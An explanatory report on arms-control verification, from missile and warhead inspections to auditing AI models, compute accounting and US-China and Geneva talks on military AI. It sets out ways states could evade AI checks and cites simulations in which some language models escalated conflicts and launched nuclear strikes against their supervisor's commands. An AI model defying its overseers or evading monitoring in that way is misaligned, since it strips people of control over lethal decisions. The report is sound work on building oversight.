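Arms control treaties worked best when they limited large objects that inspectors could count, such as missiles, which are hard to hide and slow to build. Inspectors can tell two missiles apart by markings such as a serial number, but such markings would not help them tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory.

Both sides also needed to gain something. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than three times as many warheads as the United States. Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian compliance and the U.S. policy response* attributes this to the Soviet military's deep worry about American missiles in Europe, especially the Pershing II, and to the great strain on the Soviet economy. North Korea had no comparable reason to let inspectors see its waste sites.

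Having several independent sources of evidence also helped. To deceive New START's inspectors, a state would have had to falsify its data, satisfy the team at the base and avoid contradicting satellite images. In North Korea, satellite images and laboratory samples each supported a suspicion that the declared figures alone would not have raised.

Once a dispute began, an agreed way to respond mattered most, but treaties handled this part worst. Joint commissions settled many technical problems between Washington and Moscow, but they could not impose a solution. Podvig and Woolf say the two countries instead tried to design treaties that could survive a serious violation long enough for the other side to react. The chemical and nuclear agencies can report a violator to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can block action against itself or an ally.

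These comparisons involve only a few treaties, and better verification may not explain why some succeeded. Podvig and Woolf note that improved relations between Washington and Moscow before the INF and START treaties made inspections easier to accept. When relations worsened, inspectors could no longer visit, even though New START still had its identifiers, quotas and commission.

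## Can an inspector verify a claim without learning the secrets behind it?

A New START inspector could count the warheads on a missile but couldn't look under their covers. States guard the shape and materials of their warheads, and the nuclear-armed parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. An auditor of the switching tool faces a milder form of the same problem. The vendor doesn't want to reveal its model, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test cases, because the vendor could train the next version to pass them.

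### Managed access at a chemical site

Under the managed access rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host of a challenge inspection can cover equipment, close rooms, remove papers, log off computers and switch off displays. The host also decides which gates the inspectors use and negotiates with them how much they can see in each place.

The host can also restrict what the inspectors look for in a sample. Their analysis may then show only whether it contains chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. This protects the recipe for a company's new drug, but a weapon made from an unlisted chemical would go undetected.

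If a site has many sensitive buildings, the host can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of them to enter. Inspectors who pick 10 of 40 buildings at random have a 25 per cent chance of entering the right one if a single building hides a weapons laboratory, and about a 70 per cent chance of entering at least one if four do. The host doesn't know their choice in advance, so it would have to clean up every laboratory.

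The host could show that a covered object or closed room is unrelated to the suspected violation by lifting part of the cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. The inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, and they can't keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. Nobody has yet tested these rules in a real challenge inspection.

The same approach could work in a control room. A transmission company could cover the screens that show the supply to a military base and let the auditor pick which servers to examine.

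### Covered warheads and closed canisters

A cover that hides a warhead's secrets can also hide a violation. Under New START, inspectors could therefore measure a rigid cover before the host put it over a warhead. If the host prepared the missile's front section in a closed room, inspectors searched the room beforehand, watched or sealed the exits, and searched it again afterwards for warheads the host had removed. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the covered warheads from no more than five metres away.

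The earlier START treaty needed extra rules for the covers on one Russian missile, the SS-25. According to a US Department of Defense text, the United States understood that Russia would allow additional measurements, visual checks and seals to confirm how its staff had fitted the cover.

A host might also claim that an object beside the warheads wasn't nuclear. New START allowed it to prove this with a neutron detector, because plutonium gives off neutrons. The two sides measured the background radiation, then added four times the square root of that count to set a limit. With a background of 100 counts, the limit was 140. An object that gave 140 counts or fewer passed as non-nuclear. Random variation would very rarely push a harmless object over the limit.

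Inspectors under the INF Treaty used neutrons to tell two missiles apart. The treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which had a longer range. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases for the new missile, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so the two missiles gave off different patterns of neutrons.

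In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both missiles at Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. On later visits, inspectors measured the outside of each canister and compared the results with the 1989 readings. If a reading differed by more than 50 per cent, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, regardless of the readings.

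If the SS-25 benchmark were 200 counts, any reading from 100 to 300 would pass, while three similar warheads might give about 600. Inspectors could therefore tell one warhead from three using a crude measurement that revealed little about the warhead's design.

### Information barriers

Neither treaty required inspectors to prove that a warhead was real. A state that put dummies on its missiles would only have used up its own limit. But if a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, a state could gain by handing over a dummy and keeping the real one. Inspectors would need a much more detailed measurement to catch this, and the measurement would be secret.

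An information barrier is meant to let inspectors verify a claim without seeing the secret data behind it. NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation, describes a device that compares data from a detector with criteria set beforehand and shows inspectors only whether the object passed.

From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such a system under the Trilateral Initiative. It checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium exceeded a minimum mass, and whether its mix of isotopes (forms of the element with different weights) was within set limits. The three parties never put the system into regular use.

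These checks use the attribute method, in which the two sides agree on a few properties that a genuine object must have. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host that knows the thresholds also knows exactly how to cheat without detection. If a component contained 4 kilograms of plutonium and the minimum was 2, the host could keep almost half and still pass. A lump of plutonium that had never been in a weapon could also pass.

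The template method compares each object with a reference warhead. It would detect missing plutonium more reliably, but the inspectors have to know that the reference is genuine. They might take it from a deployed missile chosen at random, since a state is unlikely to rely on fake warheads for its defence.

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain couldn't share warhead designs with it. The two countries each built a prototype to a joint design. Each prototype had a gamma-ray detector and a control unit that was meant to show a green light if it found fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and a red light if it didn't.

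Norway and Britain also practised managed access in exercises with invented countries. In 2009 Norway played Torland, a state with nuclear weapons, while British inspectors from "Luvania" watched it dismantle a pretend weapon. The object contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that isn't used as bomb fuel (UK government, 2012). In 2010 the countries swapped roles, and Britain hosted a visit. Using cobalt allowed everyone to discuss the equipment freely, but the exercises tested the procedures and electronics, not whether the equipment could recognise a warhead.

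### Can both sides trust the same device?

The host needs to know that the device won't leak the host's secrets, and the inspectors need to know that it won't show a green light for a fake. According to the UK government, the system can succeed only if both sides fully trust it. Building the device together helps, but the host usually keeps it between inspections and could alter it.

A host could add a hidden fault to a chip when designing, making, assembling or shipping it. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues examine this problem in a 2014 paper in *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, the proceedings of an INMM workshop on nuclear materials. To make such tampering harder, the inspectors could choose one of ten circuits at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. A host that altered only one circuit would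 have just a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors used it, while altering all ten would go unnoticed only if the inspectors missed the fault in all nine they took apart.

Inspectors might well miss a hidden flaw in the measuring device. Philippe and colleagues describe changes inside individual transistors that nobody could detect at the time, and faults that appear only at a certain temperature. After the measurement, the host would generally refuse to let the inspectors examine the device again, because it had handled secret data.

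Trust also depends on the people involved. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes six exercises in which students from countries including Russia, Egypt and the United States helped researchers study what makes inspectors confident in a result.

### A zero-knowledge test for warheads

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) proposes a way to verify warheads without ever recording the secret. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing why it is true.

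The test fires neutrons through a warhead at a set of detectors behind it. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the inside, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host loads each detector with a secret number of counts beforehand. Glaser (2015) describes the procedure:

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead and a total that every detector should show, such as 5,000.
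2. The host prepares two sets of detectors. It loads each one with the "negative" of the reference warhead's image, so that a detector that will receive few neutrons starts with a high count.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the test object.
4. They fire neutrons through both objects, and the detectors add the new counts to the old ones.
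5. The inspector reads the totals. If both objects are genuine, every detector shows about 5,000.

The table gives invented numbers for three detectors and a fake that lets too many neutrons through in one place.

| Detector | Secret preload | Counts from a genuine warhead | Genuine total | Counts from the fake | Fake total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,200 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 2,400 | 5,600 |
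| B | 1,800 | 3,200 | 5,000 | 3,200 | 5,000 |
| C | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 5,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals, which are all the same for a genuine warhead and so reveal nothing about its design. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is about 71, so the extra 600 in detector A is far too large to be due to chance.

A dishonest host could prepare one set of detectors to match the fake, with a preload of 2,600 in detector A. The fake would then pass if the inspector used that set on it. But if the inspector used that set on the reference warhead, its detector A would show 4,400, and detector A in the other set would show 5,600 on the fake. The host has a 50 per cent chance of going undetected once and about a 3 per cent chance of going undetected five times in a row.

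The random variation could also reveal the hidden counts, because a count of 1,800 typically varies by 42 and a count of 4,500 by 67. If the preloads were exact, an inspector could work out the hidden counts by repeating the test many times and measuring how much the totals varied. The host therefore adds random variation to the preloads, so that every total varies by about 71.

The detectors contain no electronics. They are tubes of gel with tiny droplets, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The host creates some bubbles before the test, and the inspector counts the total afterwards. Because the totals aren't secret, the inspector can keep examining the detectors. However, an honest host that created the wrong numbers of bubbles by mistake could reveal part of the warhead's image, so the INMM paper suggests adding a safeguard.

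Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium in computer simulations of their earlier version of the test. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Philippe and colleagues later showed they could compare objects without revealing sensitive information. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes another test that protects the information without electronics or software. None of this work used a real warhead, so it is uncertain how well such tests would work in a weapons plant.

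### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Auditors have no instrument for AI comparable to a neutron detector. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, but that no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance. Auditors therefore have to test how a model behaves, though they can still arrange to learn only an agreed result.

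Schnabl and colleagues' prototype does this by running the test inside protected hardware. For the switching tool, a test could work as follows:

1. The vendor and the auditor agree on a test program and both read its code. It will run the model on 3,000 grid states and count the plans that overload a line.
2. The vendor gives the auditor a hash of the model, and the auditor gives the vendor a hash of the test cases, so that neither can change them later.
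3. The protected hardware loads the program, and both sides check the attestation.
4. Each side encrypts its material so that only the protected area can read it.
5. The program runs the test, releases the number of failures with a signed record, and erases the model and the test cases.

The auditor never sees the model, and the vendor never sees the questions.

The result reveals very little about the model, because a count of failures between 0 and 3,000 contains less than 12 bits of information. A small model with a million 16-bit parameters contains 16 million bits. Many tests would reveal more, so the two sides should agree on how often to run them. The vendor also has to read the program carefully, because a dishonest auditor could write one that hides pieces of the model in its results.

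Secrecy makes faults harder to repair. If the vendor learns only that the tool failed 12 times, it doesn't know what to correct. The auditor could reveal those 12 cases and replace them with new ones before the next test. Reporting only a pass or fail would be even less useful and would have the same weakness as the attribute method. If the limit were 1 per cent, a model that failed in 0.9 per cent of cases would pass, and nobody would know how close it had come to failing.

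Trusting a shared device is also a problem here, because a chip with a hidden fault could leak the model or sign a false result. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop open, well-vetted security designs for AI chips and a way to scan a finished chip to check that it matches its design. They expect that states could get around chip-based checks until this research makes substantial progress.

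### Proving which model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof can show, without relying on a trusted chip, that a particular model produced a particular output. The vendor first commits to its model by publishing a short code calculated from the parameters and a secret random number. The vendor can't later switch models and still match the code. For each grid state, the vendor runs the model and calculates a proof that the committed model gives that output for that grid state. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the parameters.

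Many proof systems do this by turning the steps of the calculation into polynomials, expressions such as *x*² + 3*x*. If the vendor changes a step, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials whose highest power is a million can have the same value at a million points at most. If the auditor compares them at one point chosen at random from 2 billion billion, the chance of missing the difference is at most one in 2 trillion. The vendor mixes in random numbers so the values the auditor sees reveal nothing about the model.

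Producing a proof takes far longer than running the model. In 2024, researchers reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, another system, zkGPT, took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, an old model with roughly 120 million parameters. At those speeds, proving the results of 3,000 test cases one after another would take about a month for the larger model and 21 hours for the smaller one. The switching tool produces an output every five minutes, so if it used a model of GPT-2's size, there would be time to prove each output before the next.

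Proof systems generally work with whole numbers, so engineers have to round the model's parameters and calculations. The rounded model may occasionally choose a different plan from the original, so the auditor should test the rounded version, and the company should run that same version in its control room.

Unlike a test in protected hardware, an ordinary zero-knowledge proof reveals the questions to the vendor, which needs them to run the model. The vendor has already committed to the model, so it can't change its answers in the current test, but it could train the next version on the questions.

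A recommendation can also be dangerous even if its proof is valid, because the model will process a faulty meter reading as designed. The proof also doesn't show that the company used the committed model for anything else. To guard against this, the control-room software would have to reject every recommendation that arrived without a valid proof.

### Sending cleared auditors instead

The operator could let auditors with security clearances see the secrets. They would examine the model and its connections at the operator's site and leave with only an agreed report. They would serve the same purpose as an information barrier and raise the same difficulty, because both the operator and whoever relies on the report must trust them.

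Unlike a fixed test program, human auditors can follow up on something unexpected, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. In a control room, for example, they might find a shared password on a note beside a screen. Using human auditors also needs no new technology, so a utility could do it now.

The main weakness of supervised access is that auditors can't forget what they have seen. Escorts and covered screens reduce the risk, as they do at chemical sites, but an auditor could still remember a flaw in the model or a critical substation. When the operator checks the report for secrets, it may also remove embarrassing findings. A second person with security clearance, whom the operator didn't appoint, should therefore check what it removes.

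| Method | What it can prove | Who learns the secrets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in protected hardware | This model got this result on this test | Nobody, if the hardware and program are sound | Whether the chip is trustworthy, and how the model behaves outside the test |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gave this output for this input | The vendor sees the test questions | Whether the input was correct and the output was safe |
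| Cleared auditors on site | Nothing mathematically, but they can gather evidence on all five claims about the tool | The auditors | Whether they are honest and saw everything relevant |

Cleared auditors are the best choice for checking the switching tool's permissions and watching the engineers. A test in protected hardware would be worth adding if the vendor refused to let the auditors examine the model. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense where the two sides can't agree on a person or a chip to trust.

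### Was it the right test?

All three methods could work perfectly and still give the company false confidence. If all 3,000 test cases came from summer days, the hardware would correctly attest that the tool had passed, but the company would have no evidence about how it performs in winter storms. Baker and colleagues make the same point about international rules. Even if inspectors can verify that a model scores below a set level on a test of dangerous abilities, somebody else has to decide whether that score means the model is safe enough.

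Keeping test cases secret makes a poor selection harder to notice, because outside experts can't criticise cases they haven't seen. The auditor could publish how it chose the cases, including how many came from each season and how many involved storms or equipment failures. It could also let a second auditor examine the full set, and publish old cases once it has replaced them.

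## Could states verify each other's military and infrastructure AI?

A state could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a rival that a particular model produced a particular answer, but the proof wouldn't show how many other models the state was training or whether any of them could launch a missile. The evidence inspectors need depends on what the states have promised.

| Promise | Example | Evidence inspectors need | A way to cheat |
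|---|---|---|---|
| Limit large-scale training and use | No training run above 10²⁶ operations without agreed safety tests | Where the AI chips are and what they have been doing | Hide a data centre, or misdescribe its work |
| Keep AI from controlling certain functions | Only a person can order a nuclear launch | Every route by which a command could arrive | Connect the AI after the inspectors leave |
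| Test systems to an agreed standard | Every targeting model must pass a test that includes civilian vehicles | The test, the result and proof that the tested model is the one in use | Test one model and deploy another |

A state could account for every chip in its data centres and still let a small program fire its missiles.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues examine rules on large-scale computing, which they define as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to check that a state's declared models and their outputs came from the process it described, and that the models have the required properties. They would also have to look for undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres, since a declaration can be incomplete, as Iraq's was in the 1980s.

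Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification. In principle, each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against a hostile state |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers could add some to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
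| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much work the chips did | Existing chips would do, but the analysis has unsolved problems and needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon, but may fail if few people know of the violation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start soon, but depend on how well people lie |
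| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and surveillance | Already in use, but other states may find the evidence hard to check |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could, for now, evade the taps and sensors as well as the chip features, so an agreement signed today would depend mostly on people. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If 200 people know, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will report it. If the state tells only 20 people, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The state would probably choose the 20 most loyal people, which would lower the chance further.

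That choice would also make interviews less useful, so the layers aren't fully independent. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each missed half of all violations independently, only one violation in eight would escape all three. A small, disciplined team could escape detection much more often than that.

The checks could do harm too. A chip feature that reports violations might also allow the chip to be switched off remotely, giving whoever controlled the feature great power over another country's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

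### What does an 8 per cent gap show?

Network taps and sensors could support compute accounting, in which a state shows that its declared work used nearly all the time available on its chips. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month of 720 hours, they can supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the state's records cover 6.6 million, the missing 600,000 chip-hours are about 8 per cent of the total, equivalent to about 833 chips running all month.

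Chips break down, wait for data and stand idle between jobs, so this gap doesn't show that anyone cheated. But if the records are accurate, it limits how much secret work the data centre could have done. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the missing time is enough for about 9 × 10²³ operations. A secret training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Illinois law, would take almost ten years at that rate. A state with 100 such data centres could finish in about five weeks if it could make the spare chips work together.

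The state could also overstate the computing time its declared jobs needed. If they needed only 6 million chip-hours and it recorded 10 per cent more, it would have 1.2 million chip-hours to spare, twice the visible gap. Inspectors could re-run a random sample of the jobs on a computer both sides trust and time them. Even then, the state might declare a slow program, run a faster one that gives the same result, and use the time it saved. Baker and colleagues therefore want better ways to estimate how efficiently each job could run.

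A power meter would help to explain the missing hours. Suppose a busy chip draws 700 watts and an idle one 100. The chips would draw 7 megawatts if all were busy and 6.5 if 833 were idle, a difference that a meter accurate to 1 per cent could easily detect. But a high reading would show only that the chips were working. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the type of work would be difficult to identify from such measurements if a state tried to disguise it.

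Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry short text answers to users, but not the parameter updates that groups must exchange to train a large model together. One full update to a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. Sending it at 10 megabytes a second would take about five and a half hours, and a training run may need tens of thousands of updates. Methods that compress the updates or exchange them less often would make this limit less effective.

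### Inspectors instead of unfinished technology

Baker and colleagues focus much of their work on devices that protect secrets. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the ideal technology isn't ready, but argue that physical access can often replace it. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

The high-tech alternative is a chip that proves its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres from it. However, if the state extracts the chip's secret key, another device can answer in its place.

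Counting chips works well in place of that technology, but it is a poor substitute for a record of what the chips did. In the compute-accounting example, a visit would confirm the 7.2 million chip-hours available, but not the 6.6 million that the state says it used. To check the hours used, inspectors would need access to the programs and data, which a government is much less likely to allow.

Hidden data centres are a harder problem. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for buildings. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes giving each advanced chip a unique number, recording its owners and auditing a random selection. An international agency would check each country's rules, and only countries that passed could import the chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three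 companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

That gives chip exporters influence over countries that have no other supplier. They would have less influence over China, which is developing its own chips. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could legally buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But he thought China's own industry was probably many years behind.

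None of this would reveal much about most systems in control rooms or on battlefields. Suppose an army trains a small image-recognition model on eight chips for 100 hours. That takes 800 chip-hours, about 0.01 per cent of the data centre's monthly total, and the finished model might run on a single chip in a drone. A limit on large-scale computing could restrict the general-purpose models that armed forces buy, but it would not cover the drone's model or the switching tool.

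### Verification zones

Inspectors can check a ban on AI control by tracing where a command comes from, as an auditor would trace the switching tool's routes to a breaker. They don't need to count chips, and Mittelsteadt argues that they don't need to read all of a weapon's software, which no army would allow and few inspectors could understand.

He divides the weapon into "verification zones", where inspectors can examine the code or hardware, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. Because a quarantine zone might contain AI, it must not send commands to the restricted function. The operating system, which coordinates the rest of the software, would usually be in quarantine.

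On an armed drone, the weapon-release unit would be in a verification zone. Inspectors might find that it accepts commands only from the operator's console on the ground. They would then have to examine the console, because a program there could send a release command without the operator. The drone's navigation software could remain secret as long as it had no way to send commands to the release unit.

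Inspectors could also look for AI chips and trace what those chips control. But a small model can run on an ordinary processor, so finding no AI chips doesn't prove that there is no AI.

The main weakness is that a software update after the inspection could let the drone choose its own targets, and no inspector will be present during a battle. Comparing hashes at the next visit would reveal the change only if the army hadn't reversed it. Mittelsteadt also suggests a device that would monitor the faint radiation electronics give off as they run code and report anything unusual. He says engineers still need to establish whether his methods would work in practice.

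### Could inspectors verify that people control nuclear launch?

In 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* recalls. In simplified form, such a decision might involve four steps:

1. Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, and software combines their readings.
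2. Officers assess the warning and brief the country's leader.
3. The leader decides and sends a coded order.
4. Crews check the code and launch the missiles.

Inspectors could put a verification zone around the equipment that sends and receives the order. If they traced every route into the zone, they could show that the order has to come from a person.

Such an inspection would reveal little about the first two steps. If an AI system reports 200 incoming missiles and the leader has ten minutes to respond, a person makes the decision using evidence that comes almost entirely from the machine. This is a realistic concern. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan for a joint command network, which uses AI to interpret information, includes links to nuclear command systems.

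States would also have good reason to refuse the inspection. Inspectors would learn how a launch order travels and therefore where to block it, and a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate may be quicker to launch in a crisis. Inspectors would also need to see every launch site, since a site they hadn't visited could have a second route for launch orders.

For now, the two countries could realistically explain their procedures to each other and perhaps demonstrate equipment from a retired system. This would show that it is possible to keep a person in control, but not that either country does so.

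### Standards of testing

A state that promises to test its AI has to prove that it tested the right model, that nobody interfered with the test, and that the test measures something useful. Scher and Thiergart think protected hardware could help with the first two, but that existing chips may not resist a well-resourced state. They think the science of testing AI is still too young to establish many important properties.

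Countries may find it easier to agree on a testing standard for power grids than for weapons. Suppose two countries have connected grids and each uses a tool like the transmission company's. A bad switching plan in one country could cause a blackout in both, so each has a reason to tell the other about faults. They could agree to test the tools against the same set of storms and equipment failures, let engineers from both companies watch the tests, and tell each other about every new model version.

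An army won't want a rival to know about weaknesses in its AI, such as a targeting model that fails on vehicles under snow. A confidential test could reveal only whether a model passed or failed, but the two sides would first have to agree on the test images. Each would want images that its own model handled well, and a rival that saw them would learn what the model was built to recognise.

### Does AI leave anything to measure?

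Fujimoto and Benz object mainly that AI has no counterpart to the neutron detector. No instrument can show whether a model will behave as instructed, and methods for interpreting a model's internal computations don't yet give conclusive evidence. They also cite arguments that AI is harder to control because private companies lead its development, small laboratories can make advances, and the technology can change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

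Even the state that owns a system may not know how it will behave. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which all five language models tested, including GPT-4, tended to escalate conflicts. In later simulations, some of the 12 models launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's commands. These were older models in invented crises, so the results are weak evidence about systems in use now. But they show how a government could honestly declare a system safe and be wrong.

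AI computing leaves physical traces. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests tracking how much computing each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material. This would work better for large training runs than for AI running on drones, and inspectors would struggle to separate military from civilian work on the same chips.

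Mittelsteadt's approach is better for weapons because it doesn't require anyone to predict what the model will do. If no AI output can reach the trigger, the model can't fire the weapon even if it doesn't follow its instructions. The sceptics also expect AI inspections to reveal more than nuclear inspections ever did. Nuclear inspectors could use neutron measurements to check that a canister held the permitted missile, but not to find out whether its owner intended to launch it.

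The objection remains strong when a rule depends on judgement, such as a requirement that a weapon distinguish soldiers from civilians, because states could not verify compliance by counting chips or mapping connections.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed such rules in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injuries. On 5 September 2026, a group of government experts finished three years of work on a text about lethal autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 member states adopted the non-binding text by consensus, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

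Negotiators at the UN talks on autonomous weapons removed language that would have helped inspectors. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had welcomed a paragraph in the July draft that required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version drops all four terms, along with references to design and development. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

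Traceability matters most for verification. Without records of which commands a weapon received, investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Removing the word "traceability" doesn't stop a state from keeping such records, but it gives other states less basis for requesting them.

Human Rights Watch and Reuters mention no inspections, declarations or other checks between states in their accounts of the final text. This suggests that verification isn't a major part of it, though the text may still address the subject. An earlier draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025) of the convention's expert group, would have let states keep a minimum number of otherwise banned weapons for training and developing countermeasures, but required them to destroy the weapons afterwards. Inspectors could count drones and watch their destruction, but a banned drone might differ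 from a permitted one only in its software.

States also disagree about what human control means. In a UN transcript from September, Türkiye says the text shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. An inspector couldn't judge compliance until states agreed whether a person must approve each target or only the mission.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November by giving experts two years to develop an instrument. They will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, the Turkish news site Anews reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference used "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, although most countries supported them. The month before, 163 states had backed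 a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

Even a binding instrument might lack inspectors, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. The experts could at least ask states to keep command logs and explain how they test their weapons. States would find these duties easier to accept than foreign inspections, and any future inspectors would need the records.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to begin a government dialogue on AI. In September they announced an incident channel and planned further talks by November, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two countries would also share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

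On 20 November, the day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that President Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different promises. A drone that selects and attacks one vehicle on its own would break a rule about all military decisions, but might not break a rule about major operations. Chinese state media gave a vaguer account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

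No written statement released after the talks between Trump and Xi included their agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published the following week. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors would therefore have no text to check a weapon against. A useful first step would be for both governments to publish the same sentence setting out the agreement and define the word "major".

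The two governments also disagree about who should make international rules for AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so he is unlikely to support an international inspection agency soon.

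### Confidence-building measures

States that can't agree on limits or inspections can still adopt confidence-building measures, which are steps to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that these measures could come first.

The planned US-China incident channel is one example. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. He adds that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

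Public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The threshold for sending an alert will matter. If American companies had 1,000 minor incidents a year and the government reported them all, Chinese officials would receive about three alerts a day and might overlook a serious one. If the government reported only incidents that caused deaths, a warning about an uncontrolled AI agent in a power company's network would come too late.

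The receiving government would also have to decide whether to believe the message. If an AI agent from one country disabled a substation in the other, the first government could say it was an accident even if it was a deliberate attack. The sender could make its account more credible by naming the model, helping to stop the agent, and immediately sharing part of its logs and a hash of the rest.

The two countries could prepare for this without revealing any real system. They could invent a power company, run an AI agent in a copy of its network, and practise sending alerts and examining logs, much as Britain and Norway used invented countries to practise inspecting a warhead. Such exercises would train people who might have to inspect a real weapon, though they wouldn't catch a state that hides one.
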